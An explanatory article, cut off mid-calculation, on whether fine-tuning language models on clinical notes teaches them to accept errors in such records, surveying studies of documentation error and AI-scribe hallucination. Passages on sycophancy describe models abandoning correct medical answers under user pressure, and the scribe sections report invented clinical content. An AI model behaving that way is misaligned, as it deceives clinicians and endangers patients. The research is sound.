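# Does fine-tuning on clinical notes and other institutional records teach language models to trust them uncritically?

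## What would it mean for a model to defer to a kind of document?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers adapt these models to medicine, law and finance by training them further on text from those fields. Some of this text comes from institutional records, which hospitals, courts and companies produce in their routine work and treat as the official account of events. These records contain mistakes. A model trained on thousands of them learns their vocabulary and layout, and it might also learn to take their contents as true. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with clinical notes, the free text that clinicians write in a patient's record.

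Applied to a model, "trust" and "defer" describe only behaviour. A model accepts a false statement when it repeats the statement, acts on it or fails to flag it. Its acceptance rate is the share of false statements it accepts.

### How a model comes to learn from medical text

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer shows the model a very large body of text and has it assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). This average doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence counts the same as an equally predictable true one.

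The scale of training is easiest to see in models whose developers publish everything, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given inputs. Olmo's developers then applied preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. For the larger reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about nine.

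Domain fine-tuning applies the same tools to one field. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how medical developers do this. Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next token, this time on medical text. One system in the survey, EHR-R1, used 3.5 million records that follow patients over time. Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of questions and answers, which come from medical experts or, because experts are expensive, from a stronger model. If the task is to write notes, the answer can be a human-written reference note. Many developers then add reinforcement learning.

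Hospital records attract developers because they already exist in bulk. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a method for turning completed patient histories into questions about what happened next. The later record supplies the answers, so nobody has to label outcomes by hand.

The choice of starting model affects what a before-and-after comparison can show about fine-tuning. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compares several medical models with the models they were built from. MediPhi was built from Phi-3.5-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, while Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha was built from a base version of Llama 3 with no instruction tuning. Any difference between Aloe and its base model therefore mixes the effect of medical text with the effect of learning to answer questions.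 The right comparison is a matched pair, meaning a fine-tuned model and the exact model it came from, but researchers still need to check what else changed between the two.

### What a clinical note is and who reads it

A progress note records one visit or one day in hospital, and a discharge summary records a whole stay. Both are kept in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that also holds test results, medication lists and billing codes. Many notes follow a format that the physician Lawrence Weed proposed in the late 1960s: the patient's account, the examination and test findings, the clinician's conclusions, and the plan for care.

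Hanson, Stephens and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, interviewed 163 people at six US military health facilities about what makes a note good. The note writers included physicians, trainees, nurse practitioners, dentists and psychologists. The readers included nurses, pharmacists, social workers, billing coders, safety managers and the patients themselves. The groups agreed on a lot, but only clinicians and administrators wanted notes that translate easily into billing codes, and only patients wanted their problems ranked by priority. The researchers point out that a note that works well for billing or legal purposes may work badly for communication between physicians.

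Payment rules have shaped what clinical notes say. According to *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, US billing guidelines from 1995 and 1997 tied the fee for a consultation to what the physician documented rather than what they did. Physicians began to fill notes after the fact with phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative". EHR software made this easier with templates that insert a complete normal examination at one click and with copy-forward, which reuses text from an earlier note. The College accepts both practices if the signed note accurately reflects the visit, but warns that both spread incorrect text.

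Courts have long treated an unaltered medical record from the time of the events as more trustworthy than the doctor's or patient's memory, as Kuhn and colleagues note. US evidence law generally excludes hearsay, which covers most documents because they report what other people did and said. The LSU Law Center's *Business Records Exception to Hearsay* explains that a medical record can be admitted under an exception for records made in the regular course of business. Under *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the exception fails if the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances of preparation indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The same rule lets a party use a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen. Physicians often reason the same way and assume a patient does not have diabetes if it is absent from the problem list, so an omission can mislead as badly as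 a false statement.

Software now writes the first draft of many clinical notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes how ambient AI scribes record the conversation between patient and clinician and turn it into a draft that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that several processing steps separate the conversation from the draft, so the draft is not a direct record of the visit.

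Readers can rarely tell from the wording of a clinical note whether a sentence reports something the clinician saw that morning or comes from a template, last month's note or a scribe's reconstruction of a conversation.

### Deference as a difference between two rates

Suppose a model accepts 65% of the false statements that researchers plant in clinical notes. That number alone says nothing about notes, because the model might accept 65% of false statements anywhere. Genre deference is the part that the document accounts for:

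genre deference = acceptance rate in notes − acceptance rate for the same statements in neutral text

Neutral text here means a plain paragraph with no heading, author or clinical layout. Trained-in deference is the change that fine-tuning makes to this difference:

trained-in deference = genre deference after fine-tuning − genre deference before it

The closest precedent for the measure is *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). It gave models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person or thing, for example about someone's nationality, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer. It then attributed one table to, say, a government agency and the other to a social media user, and recorded the probabilities again. The source preference is the change in these probabilities. Using fictional subjects kept the models' prior knowledge out of the result,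 and presenting every pair in both orders offset any preference for whichever table came first. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) similarly holds each claim identical while varying the informant. Clinical notes complicate the design because they differ from plain paragraphs in their abbreviations and layout as well as in their label. An experiment can vary the label and the style separately to find out which affects the model.

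Researchers could take 200 false statements, such as "no known drug allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and put each one once in a progress note and once in a plain paragraph. They could then test a general model before and after fine-tuning it on hospital notes. The table gives three results they might find, with invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | Accepted in notes | Accepted in neutral text | Genre deference | Trained-in deference |
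|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 30% | 10 points | n/a |
| After: trusts notes more | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 20 points |
| After: trusts everything more | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0 points |
| After: trusts plain text less | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |

The model that trusts everything more has become worse at its job, since it now accepts 60% of false notes, up from 40%, but fine-tuning has taught it nothing particular about notes. The model that trusts plain text less shows positive trained-in deference, although it accepts as many false notes as before. A single difference can hide either case, so a study should report all four underlying rates. It also needs many statements. With 200 per condition, and treating the four rates as independent, the standard error on trained-in deference is about seven points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point change but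 far too large to detect a five-point one. Using the same statements in every condition usually reduces the error somewhat.

### When trust is uncritical

Some trust in notes is right. Someone reading a three-week-old note cannot go back and examine the patient as she was then, and the note is often the only evidence of how she described her symptoms. A model that doubted every line would accept no false statements, but it would have no clinical use because it would flag the true ones too. A sound test therefore includes true statements as well as false ones. Excessive doubt is a practical risk. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) told models to check their sources' statistics, and the models that grew more doubtful of impossible figures also tended to mark down valid ones.

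The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long-running dispute between two camps over how much a hearer may trust a speaker. One camp, going back to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and worries that requiring less would permit gullibility. The other, going back to Thomas Reid, holds that a hearer has a right to believe by default. Both agree that trust lapses when the hearer has an unanswered reason to think the statement false. The evidence rule for business records is similar in that it admits records by default but provides a way to defeat that default.

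Based on that shared condition, a model's trust in a note can be defined as uncritical if it does not fall when there is good reason to doubt the note. The reason may be in the note itself, as when the history describes pain in the left knee but the plan lists an injection into the right. It may be in the test results, as when the note describes kidney function as normal but the laboratory values show that it is severely impaired. It may also come from established medicine. A note that lists daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis should make any informed reader doubt it, because patients take the drug once a week for that condition and daily doses can kill. This last kind of conflict, between the text in the prompt and what the model learned in training, is called a knowledge conflict.

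Researchers can measure the response by presenting the same false statement with and without the contradicting evidence. If acceptance drops from 65% to 20% (invented figures again), the model trusts notes but checks them. A drop from 65% to 63% would mean the contradiction made almost no difference.

Accepting a false claim is therefore sometimes not a fault. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) defines calibrated vigilance as scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be, and counts readers as calibrated even when they believe a false claim, if nothing they knew gave them reason to doubt it. If a note wrongly denies an allergy and the rest of the record doesn't mention allergies, a model that believes the note has done what a competent doctor would do. A moderate amount of genre deference may even be correct, since a signed note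 probably deserves more credit than an anonymous paragraph. Pradhan and Goley make a similar point about statistics: it is reasonable to give weight to a source with a sound method, and the error is failing to check the reported numbers against that method. Testing whether fine-tuning teaches *uncritical* trust therefore requires measuring both how much deference it adds and how much it changes the extent to which contradictions lower acceptance.

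### Sycophancy, faithful summaries and ignorance

Several other behaviours produce the same visible result, a model repeating something false from a note.

Sycophancy is the best-known form of deference in language models. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives its popular definition as a tendency to match the user's beliefs over the truth. The clearest test has the model answer before the user disagrees. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked models medical questions, kept only the trials in which the first answer was correct, and then had the user assert a false claim, sometimes as a physician and sometimes citing invented journal articles. A model that then abandons its correct answer has deferred to the user. Genre deference, or deference to a kind of document, can occur even when the user has no opinion or is asking because the note looks odd. The two are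 hard to tell apart when a doctor pastes in her own note and asks the model to confirm it. An experiment can separate them by keeping the user's words fixed and neutral and changing only the document.

Faithful summarising is harder to separate from genre deference, because the model is doing what it was asked. Researchers usually call a summary faithful if the source document supports every sentence in it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally, assumes that the document and outside knowledge do not contradict each other, and removes self-contradictory documents from its test set. Those choices suit its purpose, but they exclude every case that matters here. By its standard, a summary that repeats the mistaken daily methotrexate dose is fully faithful. Subtracting how often the model repeats the same error from a plain paragraph, as the definition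 of genre deference does, helps separate the two, since a model that is only summarising faithfully will repeat it just as readily from either source. It also helps to ask "What should this patient take tomorrow?" instead of "Summarise this note", because the first question calls for judgement and the second invites repetition.

A model may also accept an error out of ignorance. If it does not know how often patients take methotrexate, it cannot recognize a wrong schedule in any document. Researchers can check for this by asking about the drug in a separate prompt, then excluding statements the model lacks the knowledge to judge. Medical fine-tuning complicates the comparison because it may add that knowledge. A model trained on notes could become better at catching errors that contradict medical knowledge but worse at catching errors that contradict only the rest of the patient's record,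 and an average over both could show no change.

A model may also know how reliable a source is and fail to apply that knowledge. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating a wrong estimate of a source's reliability from a failure to use a correct one. For example, a model might correctly say, when asked, that copied medication lists go out of date but still act on one, and improving its estimate of their reliability would not fix that.

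### The hypothesis as four claims

The worry that training on notes breeds uncritical trust breaks down into a chain:

1. Clinical notes contain errors, both false statements and omissions of things that happened and mattered.
2. Training hides those errors. The note serves as the text to predict or as the correct answer, and nothing marks the statements in it that are false.
3. Models learn from their training which sources to trust.
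4. Models fine-tuned on notes therefore accept more false statements in notes than the models they came from.

Notes can contain errors, training can hide those errors, and models can learn to trust sources, but fine-tuning on notes may still not teach a model to trust them uncritically. Hospital records also include corrections. A later note may withdraw an earlier diagnosis, and a model that learns to predict whole records could learn from such sequences when notes tend to be wrong. Training on later events, the method in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, might even penalise a model for relying on a stale, copied statement. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow material might also make a model less likely to add warnings, so it could accept more false notes without having learned anything about notes. Evidence for the first three claims makes it more plausible that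 fine-tuning teaches uncritical trust, but only a test on matched pairs can establish it.

The same chain applies to any institutional document used as training text, including contracts, court filings and company accounts. Clinical notes remain the main case because researchers can compare them with recordings of the visits they describe. Researchers have studied legal and financial text less, but the results they do have are relevant to the chain.

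## How often are clinical notes wrong?

To check whether a clinical note is accurate, researchers need an account of the visit that does not come from the note's author. A few teams have obtained one by recording or watching visits. Their studies are small, because observation is expensive and physicians tend to resist audits, and they report widely different error rates. Together, the studies found notes that left out important information and notes that described questions and examinations for which the recording gave no evidence.

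### Notes compared with the visit

For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden audio recorders to pose as patients, because physicians may write more careful notes when they know that someone will check them. Eight actors played four scripted cases to 36 physicians, and the researchers compared the notes from 105 visits with the recordings. They counted 636 errors, of which 455 were findings the physicians left out and 181 were findings they recorded but had not made. The average note had about four omissions and just under two false findings, and 90% of the notes had at least one error.

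The researchers also worked out what each visit could be billed at, once from the note and once from the recording. The bill based on the note was higher in 21 visits and lower in four. Random errors would raise the bill about as often as they lowered it, so at least some of the errors probably occur because payment rules reward fuller documentation.

A study of emergency notes gives a better idea of which parts of a note contain unsupported material. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee physicians through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The observers recorded the conversations and used a checklist to record each step of the examination. The physicians had agreed to this but believed the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers then compared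 two routine parts of each note with these records. The recordings supported 38.5% (755 of 1,961) of the symptom groups listed in the review of systems, which groups symptoms by part of the body. The observers confirmed 53.2% (760 of 1,429) of the body systems listed in the physical examination.

The figure for symptoms depends heavily on one stock phrase. In more than half of the notes, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, and the researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 groups. When they ignored the phrase, the supported share rose to 54.2%. Three of the twelve physicians withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, which could have biased the result in either direction.

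Most of the unsupported examinations concerned parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, notes recorded an unobserved examination of that region in 3 of 55 cases, but an unobserved examination of the ears, nose or throat in 27 of 33. These numbers are small and nobody had validated this method of analysis, but the pattern is what one would expect if physicians examine the part the patient complains about and let a template fill in the rest. Two members of the team concluded in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (Berdahl and Schriger, 2020) that some research on what physicians do should not rely on their notes at all.

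Ordinary clinic notes have similar faults. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) recorded 49 visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, and two reviewers compared each note with the transcript. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but didn't. The researchers think templates are a likely cause. Whether an issue was recorded in the note depended partly on who raised it. For psychosocial issues, such as trouble affording food, 45 of the 49 notes covered what the clinician brought up, but only 22 covered what the patient brought up.

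On hospital wards a junior doctor often writes down what a senior doctor decides, which adds another chance for error. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and divided the conversations into points. A senior clinician classed 1,230 of these as major, meaning that leaving them out could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of the major points correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. (The abstract's figure of 32.4% omitted combines the last two.) The errors included a note that a urinary catheter should stay in when the surgeon had said to take it out. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% across interns, and those with more months of experience did no better. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so notes from unfilmed rounds may be worse.

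False statements about important matters are much rarer in Treloar and colleagues' ward-round study than Berdahl and colleagues' emergency study might suggest, probably because the two studies checked different things. Treloar and colleagues checked whether what people said reached the note, while Berdahl and colleagues checked whether what each routine entry described had happened. Only the second method would count an examination that a template inserted and nobody discussed as an error.

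*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings. When clinicians gave advice on smoking, the record mentioned it 31% of the time. When they gave none, the record correctly had no entry 99% of the time. An entry is therefore strong evidence that the clinician gave advice, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that they didn't, because 69% of visits with advice also lack one. Records were more complete for blood pressure, capturing 83% of measurements. Courts and physicians who treat a missing entry as a sign that nothing happened therefore have better grounds for doing so with some kinds of entry than with others.

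### What patients find in their own notes

Patients can check a note against their own medical history, which no recording of a visit contains. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020). Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those called it somewhat or very serious.

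The survey asked whether people had ever found a mistake, so 21.1% is the share of readers who reported one and is a poor guide to how many notes are wrong. The share rose with the number of notes read, from 9.9% of those who had read one to 27.0% of those who had read four or more. Only about a fifth of the invited patients replied, and some may have reported correct entries as mistakes because they misunderstood or disliked them. Patients also miss errors they lack the training to see. Among respondents who worked in health care, 30.9% reported a mistake, compared with 19.4% of the others.

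Patients described 356 very serious mistakes in enough detail for the researchers to classify them. Of these, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medications or allergies. One person found an infusion dose wrong by a factor of ten. Twenty-three reported information that belonged to another patient, and 24 said the note recorded a discussion or an action that had not happened, such as an explanation of the risks of an injection.

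### Copied and dictated text

An error in one note can spread to many others when clinicians copy text from old notes into new ones. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all of the more than 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in that patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly under half of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author.

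Duplicated text is not necessarily wrong. A patient's surgical history stays true from one visit to the next, and Steinkamp and colleagues argue that clinicians copy it because the software gives them no better way to keep it in view. Some of the matches will also come from shared templates. But copying makes agreement between notes weaker evidence that they are accurate. Five notes that give the same diagnosis may contain one opinion pasted four times. Steinkamp and colleagues add that a copied error can become impossible to correct, because there are too many copies and the software has no way to mark any of them as wrong.

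Dictation also introduces errors, though review removed most of them in one study. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) counted the errors in 217 notes from two US health organisations at three stages. The speech recognition software made 7.4 errors per 100 words. After a professional transcriptionist edited the text, 0.4 remained, and the version the physician signed had 0.3. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% and then to 7.8%. In one raw transcript, "disagreed" became "did agree", which reversed the patient's decision about a recommendation.

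These figures cover only the step from speech to text. The researchers compared each note with the physician's dictation, so if a physician dictated an examination that never took place, an exact transcription of it counted as correct. The 7.8% therefore excludes most of the errors that the recording studies were designed to find.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe works from the conversation itself, so it should avoid errors of memory, but it makes other kinds of errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at a Californian health system to judge draft notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Across 356 drafts, the physicians found omissions in 18%, hallucinations (content that nobody had mentioned) in 11.5%, and real remarks that the software had misattributed or wrongly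 included in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another added a diabetes diagnosis.

The judges in that study had been in the room, but they relied on memory and typically spent 38 seconds on the survey form. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used reviewers who could replay the audio. The researchers obtained two notes for each of 97 recorded visits, an AI draft and a reference note that a specialist physician had written from the same recording. Two clinicians rated each note without knowing whether AI or a physician had written it. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI drafts and 20% of the physicians' notes. Several of the researchers worked for Suki, the company that makes the AI scribe, though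 this result does not favor its product.

The 20% figure is surprising because these physicians had the recording and were writing for a study. Either careful human reference notes often contain invented material, or the reviewers counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. We can't tell which from a single yes-or-no question. The gap of 11 percentage points is easier to interpret because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both sets of notes.

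More recent products still make these mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in summer 2026, producing 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one against the transcript. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medications and invented patient details such as names. Two of the products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, apparently by presenting patients' descriptions as clinicians' observations. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes had an error.

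The Auditor General of Ontario found similar problems. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of 20 scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Each had processed two simulated visits, and all 20 had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). CP24 (2026) reported that some added therapy referrals or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the products dated from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the draft. The results from Fox and colleagues are fairly good evidence against the objection about age, but they don't settle the one about review.

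These audits judged drafts and did not follow them through to the signed note, so it is hard to say how much review helps. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 drafts, and physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged. The physicians were not necessarily careless, since they had no complaint about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they rated. Some errors get past review. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong.

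### Why the rates do not combine into one

It is tempting to average these results into a single error rate for clinical notes. The table shows why the average would mean nothing.

| Study | Note compared with | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul Weiner and colleagues | Hidden audio recording | Notes with any error | 90% |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Observers in the room | Examination entries without support | 46.8% |
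| Michael Weiner and colleagues | Transcript of the visit | Notes with unverifiable content | Nearly half |
| Treloar and colleagues | Film of the ward round | Major points omitted; major points wrong | 28.3%; 4.1% |
| Bell and colleagues | Patient's own knowledge | Readers who ever found a mistake | 21.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Physician's dictation | Signed notes with a clinically significant error | 7.8% |
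| Taylor and colleagues | Physician's memory | AI drafts with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| Palm and colleagues | Audio recording | AI drafts with a hallucination | 31% |
| Fox and colleagues | Transcript | AI drafts with a verified error | 31.3% |

An error rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per word, per sentence or per note. The signed notes in the dictation study had 0.3 errors per 100 words, yet 42.4% of them contained at least one error. If each of the *n* sentences in a note has an independent chance *p* of being false, the share of notes with at least one false sentence is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one hallucination in 36% of 30-sentence notes, close to the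 per-note rates in the table. Real errors tend to cluster in bad notes, which would lower the figure, but the same software could easily have a rate of 1.47% per sentence and around 30% per note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports 46 errors in 2,160 items of medication history, which also sounds low, but one of them was a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy.

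Studies also differ over what counts as an error. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* counted an inadequate history, examination or diagnosis as a documentation error, so it could find errors in 98% of 1,753 records without comparing any of them with a visit. Counts of omissions depend especially on the definition, because a reviewer has to decide what the note should have contained. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors Fox and colleagues found, but 54% to 86% of those in the earlier scribe audits they compare with their own. Results differ much less when studies count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found one in 18%.

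To measure how much the reviewer's standard affects error counts, Fox and colleagues had the same model judge the same candidate errors in a fifth of their notes, first under a strict instruction and then under a lenient one. The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. The audits that relied on human reviewers did not report how much the reviewers' standards affected their counts.

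Some of the uncorroborated entries in both studies may still be true. The observers in the emergency study followed the trainee, but a supervising physician also signed the note and could have examined the patient separately. The Veterans Affairs reviewers worked from transcripts, which would not show an examination done in silence. The difference between the median of 14 symptom groups documented and the five discussed is harder to explain this way.

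The samples were also small. Even if the 49 Veterans Affairs visits had been independent, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. They were not independent, because 11 clinicians wrote all the notes. The nine emergency physicians came from a single training programme.

Clinical notes contain errors, although the evidence doesn't support a single error rate. Studies found omissions and unsupported statements in hospitals and clinics, in human and AI-written notes, and using methods with quite different weaknesses. The evidence on where notes go wrong is more limited, but it suggests that they are more reliable on the main complaint than on routine negatives, and more reliable when they mention something than when they leave it out.

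### Which errors a reader could catch

Trusting a note is uncritical only when there is reason to doubt it, so we need to sort documentation errors by whether the contradicting evidence is in the note itself, elsewhere in the patient's record, or in neither. The studies above did not count errors this way, but they describe enough examples to show what belongs in each group.

Anyone who knows medicine can spot some errors from the note alone. ICD10monitor's *False and Nonsensical Medical Records Reportedly Not Unusual* describes a head examination that included bowel sounds, and template text that recorded normal findings for patients' missing limbs. In the dictation study, the software changed 4 mg of Rapamune, a transplant drug, to 4 mg of verapamil, a heart drug that patients normally take in far larger doses. A reader can also spot a physical examination in a note headed "telephone consultation",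 and a few omissions, such as a missing standard section. Four of the 49 Veterans Affairs notes had no assessment or plan.

Other errors look plausible until someone checks another part of the record. One ward-round note gave a patient's abdominal drain output as 280 mL when the team had said 20 mL, and a fluid chart would normally show the correct figure. Another planned a bile duct procedure for a patient who had already had it the day before, so a procedure report should exist. A patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues was advised to end a pregnancy because a sac measured 25 mm, and then found that her ultrasound report gave the measurement as 2.5 mm. Catching such errors depends on the second source being independent of the first. For example, checking the allergy list will reveal an allergy missing from a note, unless someone filled in the list from that note.

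The remaining errors cannot be detected from the record alone. A ward-round patient said that she still felt nauseous, and the note said that she denied nausea. A pianist who came in about hand pain read in the note that they had reported none. The error about psychedelic mushrooms also belongs in this group unless another entry contradicted it, as does a templated statement that the physician asked about 14 groups of symptoms. Interpreters can introduce such errors before the note is written. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two AI scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the notes, and the other carried 12. Only the patient, or someone who speaks both languages and checks a recording, could catch these mistakes.

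This last group is probably large. Omissions made up 72% of the errors in the covert recordings and 87% of those on major points in the ward rounds, and an omission rarely contradicts anything. Most of the unsupported examination entries record routine findings that would be plausible in almost any patient. Visible contradictions seem uncommon in signed notes. The Veterans Affairs reviewers rated the notes 4.6 out of 5 on average for internal consistency, the highest score on any measure, although nearly half of the notes contained something they could not verify.

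Whether an error can be detected also depends on how much of the record the reader has. A physician with the whole record can check the drain output against the fluid chart, but a model given only the progress note can detect neither the wrong figure nor the error about denied nausea.

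## Where does training treat notes as the truth?

Developers of hospital models rely heavily on clinical notes. They use notes as raw text to predict, as answers to reproduce, as the source of labels such as billing codes, and as the standard for scoring the finished model. In all four uses, an error in the notes normally counts as correct.

### Notes as text, answers and labels

The simplest way to train on notes is to have a model predict them word by word. *A large language model for electronic health records* (2022) introduced GatorTron, whose training text included 290 million notes from University of Florida Health. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models from NYU Langone Health that learned from 180 million notes written between 2003 and 2023, about 60 billion words, mixed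 with web text. The developers trained Lang1 from scratch, but with the same objective as in continued pretraining.

Before training, the Lang1 team standardised punctuation, removed malformed characters and dropped notes of fewer than ten words. These steps don't check whether a note is true, so a templated record of an examination that never took place can remain in the training data.

In supervised fine-tuning, a note can serve as the correct answer. A common task is to write the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. The model reads the earlier notes and learns to reproduce what the clinician wrote. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned a summarization model on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, using 26,104 discharge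 summaries for training and evaluation. It also added a module that checks each claim in the model's output against the patient's record. This check can catch claims the model invented, but not errors already in the record.

Hospitals have already assigned billing codes, so developers can use them as labels at no extra cost. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained models to read a discharge summary and list the matching International Classification of Diseases codes. Their fine-tuning loss is the sum of −log p(code token | summary, earlier code tokens), where the target codes are those the hospital's coders chose. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards each answer by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's codes that the hospital also assigned and R is the share of the hospital's codes that the model found.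 In a further stage, some training prompts list codes the model missed earlier and describe them as confirmed, although the only confirmation is that the hospital assigned them.

Those assignments are also flawed. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that the most common codes in MIMIC-III are missing from up to 35% of the cases that should have them. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports that many codes in the newer MIMIC-IV have no supporting evidence in the text that the model reads, because coders worked from the full chart and the public release contains only part of it.

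The F1 reward trains the model to repeat both faults. Suppose the hospital assigned ten codes and the summary supports only eight of them. A model gets 0.89 for listing those eight and 1 if it also guesses the other two. If the hospital instead overlooked a condition that the summary clearly describes, a model that lists all ten assigned codes gets 1, but adding the missing code lowers its score to 0.95.

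### Notes as the standard for scoring

Developers can score a generated summary by its overlap with a clinician's reference note, but a model then scores higher if it repeats the clinician's mistakes. They can also check the summary against the rest of the patient's record, as *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does. The system splits a summary into separate statements, retrieves the most relevant passages from the patient's notes, and uses a language model to decide whether the notes support each statement.

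Chung and colleagues call the passages from the record "facts", on the grounds that they represent known truths about the patient. They acknowledge that records contain misdiagnoses and outdated copied text, and that an error can remain in old notes after a clinician corrects it in a new one. Their system can still retrieve the old note and use it as evidence, so it may pass a summary that repeats a mistaken diagnosis and fail one that gives the right diagnosis.

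When they applied the system to summaries written by clinicians, many statements had no support in the available notes. The clinicians may still have been right, because MIMIC-III has intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics, and the clinicians had also talked to patients and colleagues. When developers use such summaries as training answers, those answers include the unsupported statements.

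### What a copied label says about reliability

A small calculation shows what a model can learn from labels that come from the note itself. Suppose a note records whether a patient has diabetes, and such entries are right with probability *a* = 0.9. The model reads the note and assigns probability *q* to the note's version. If the developer copied the label from the note, the label always agrees with the note, and the average loss is

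−ln *q*

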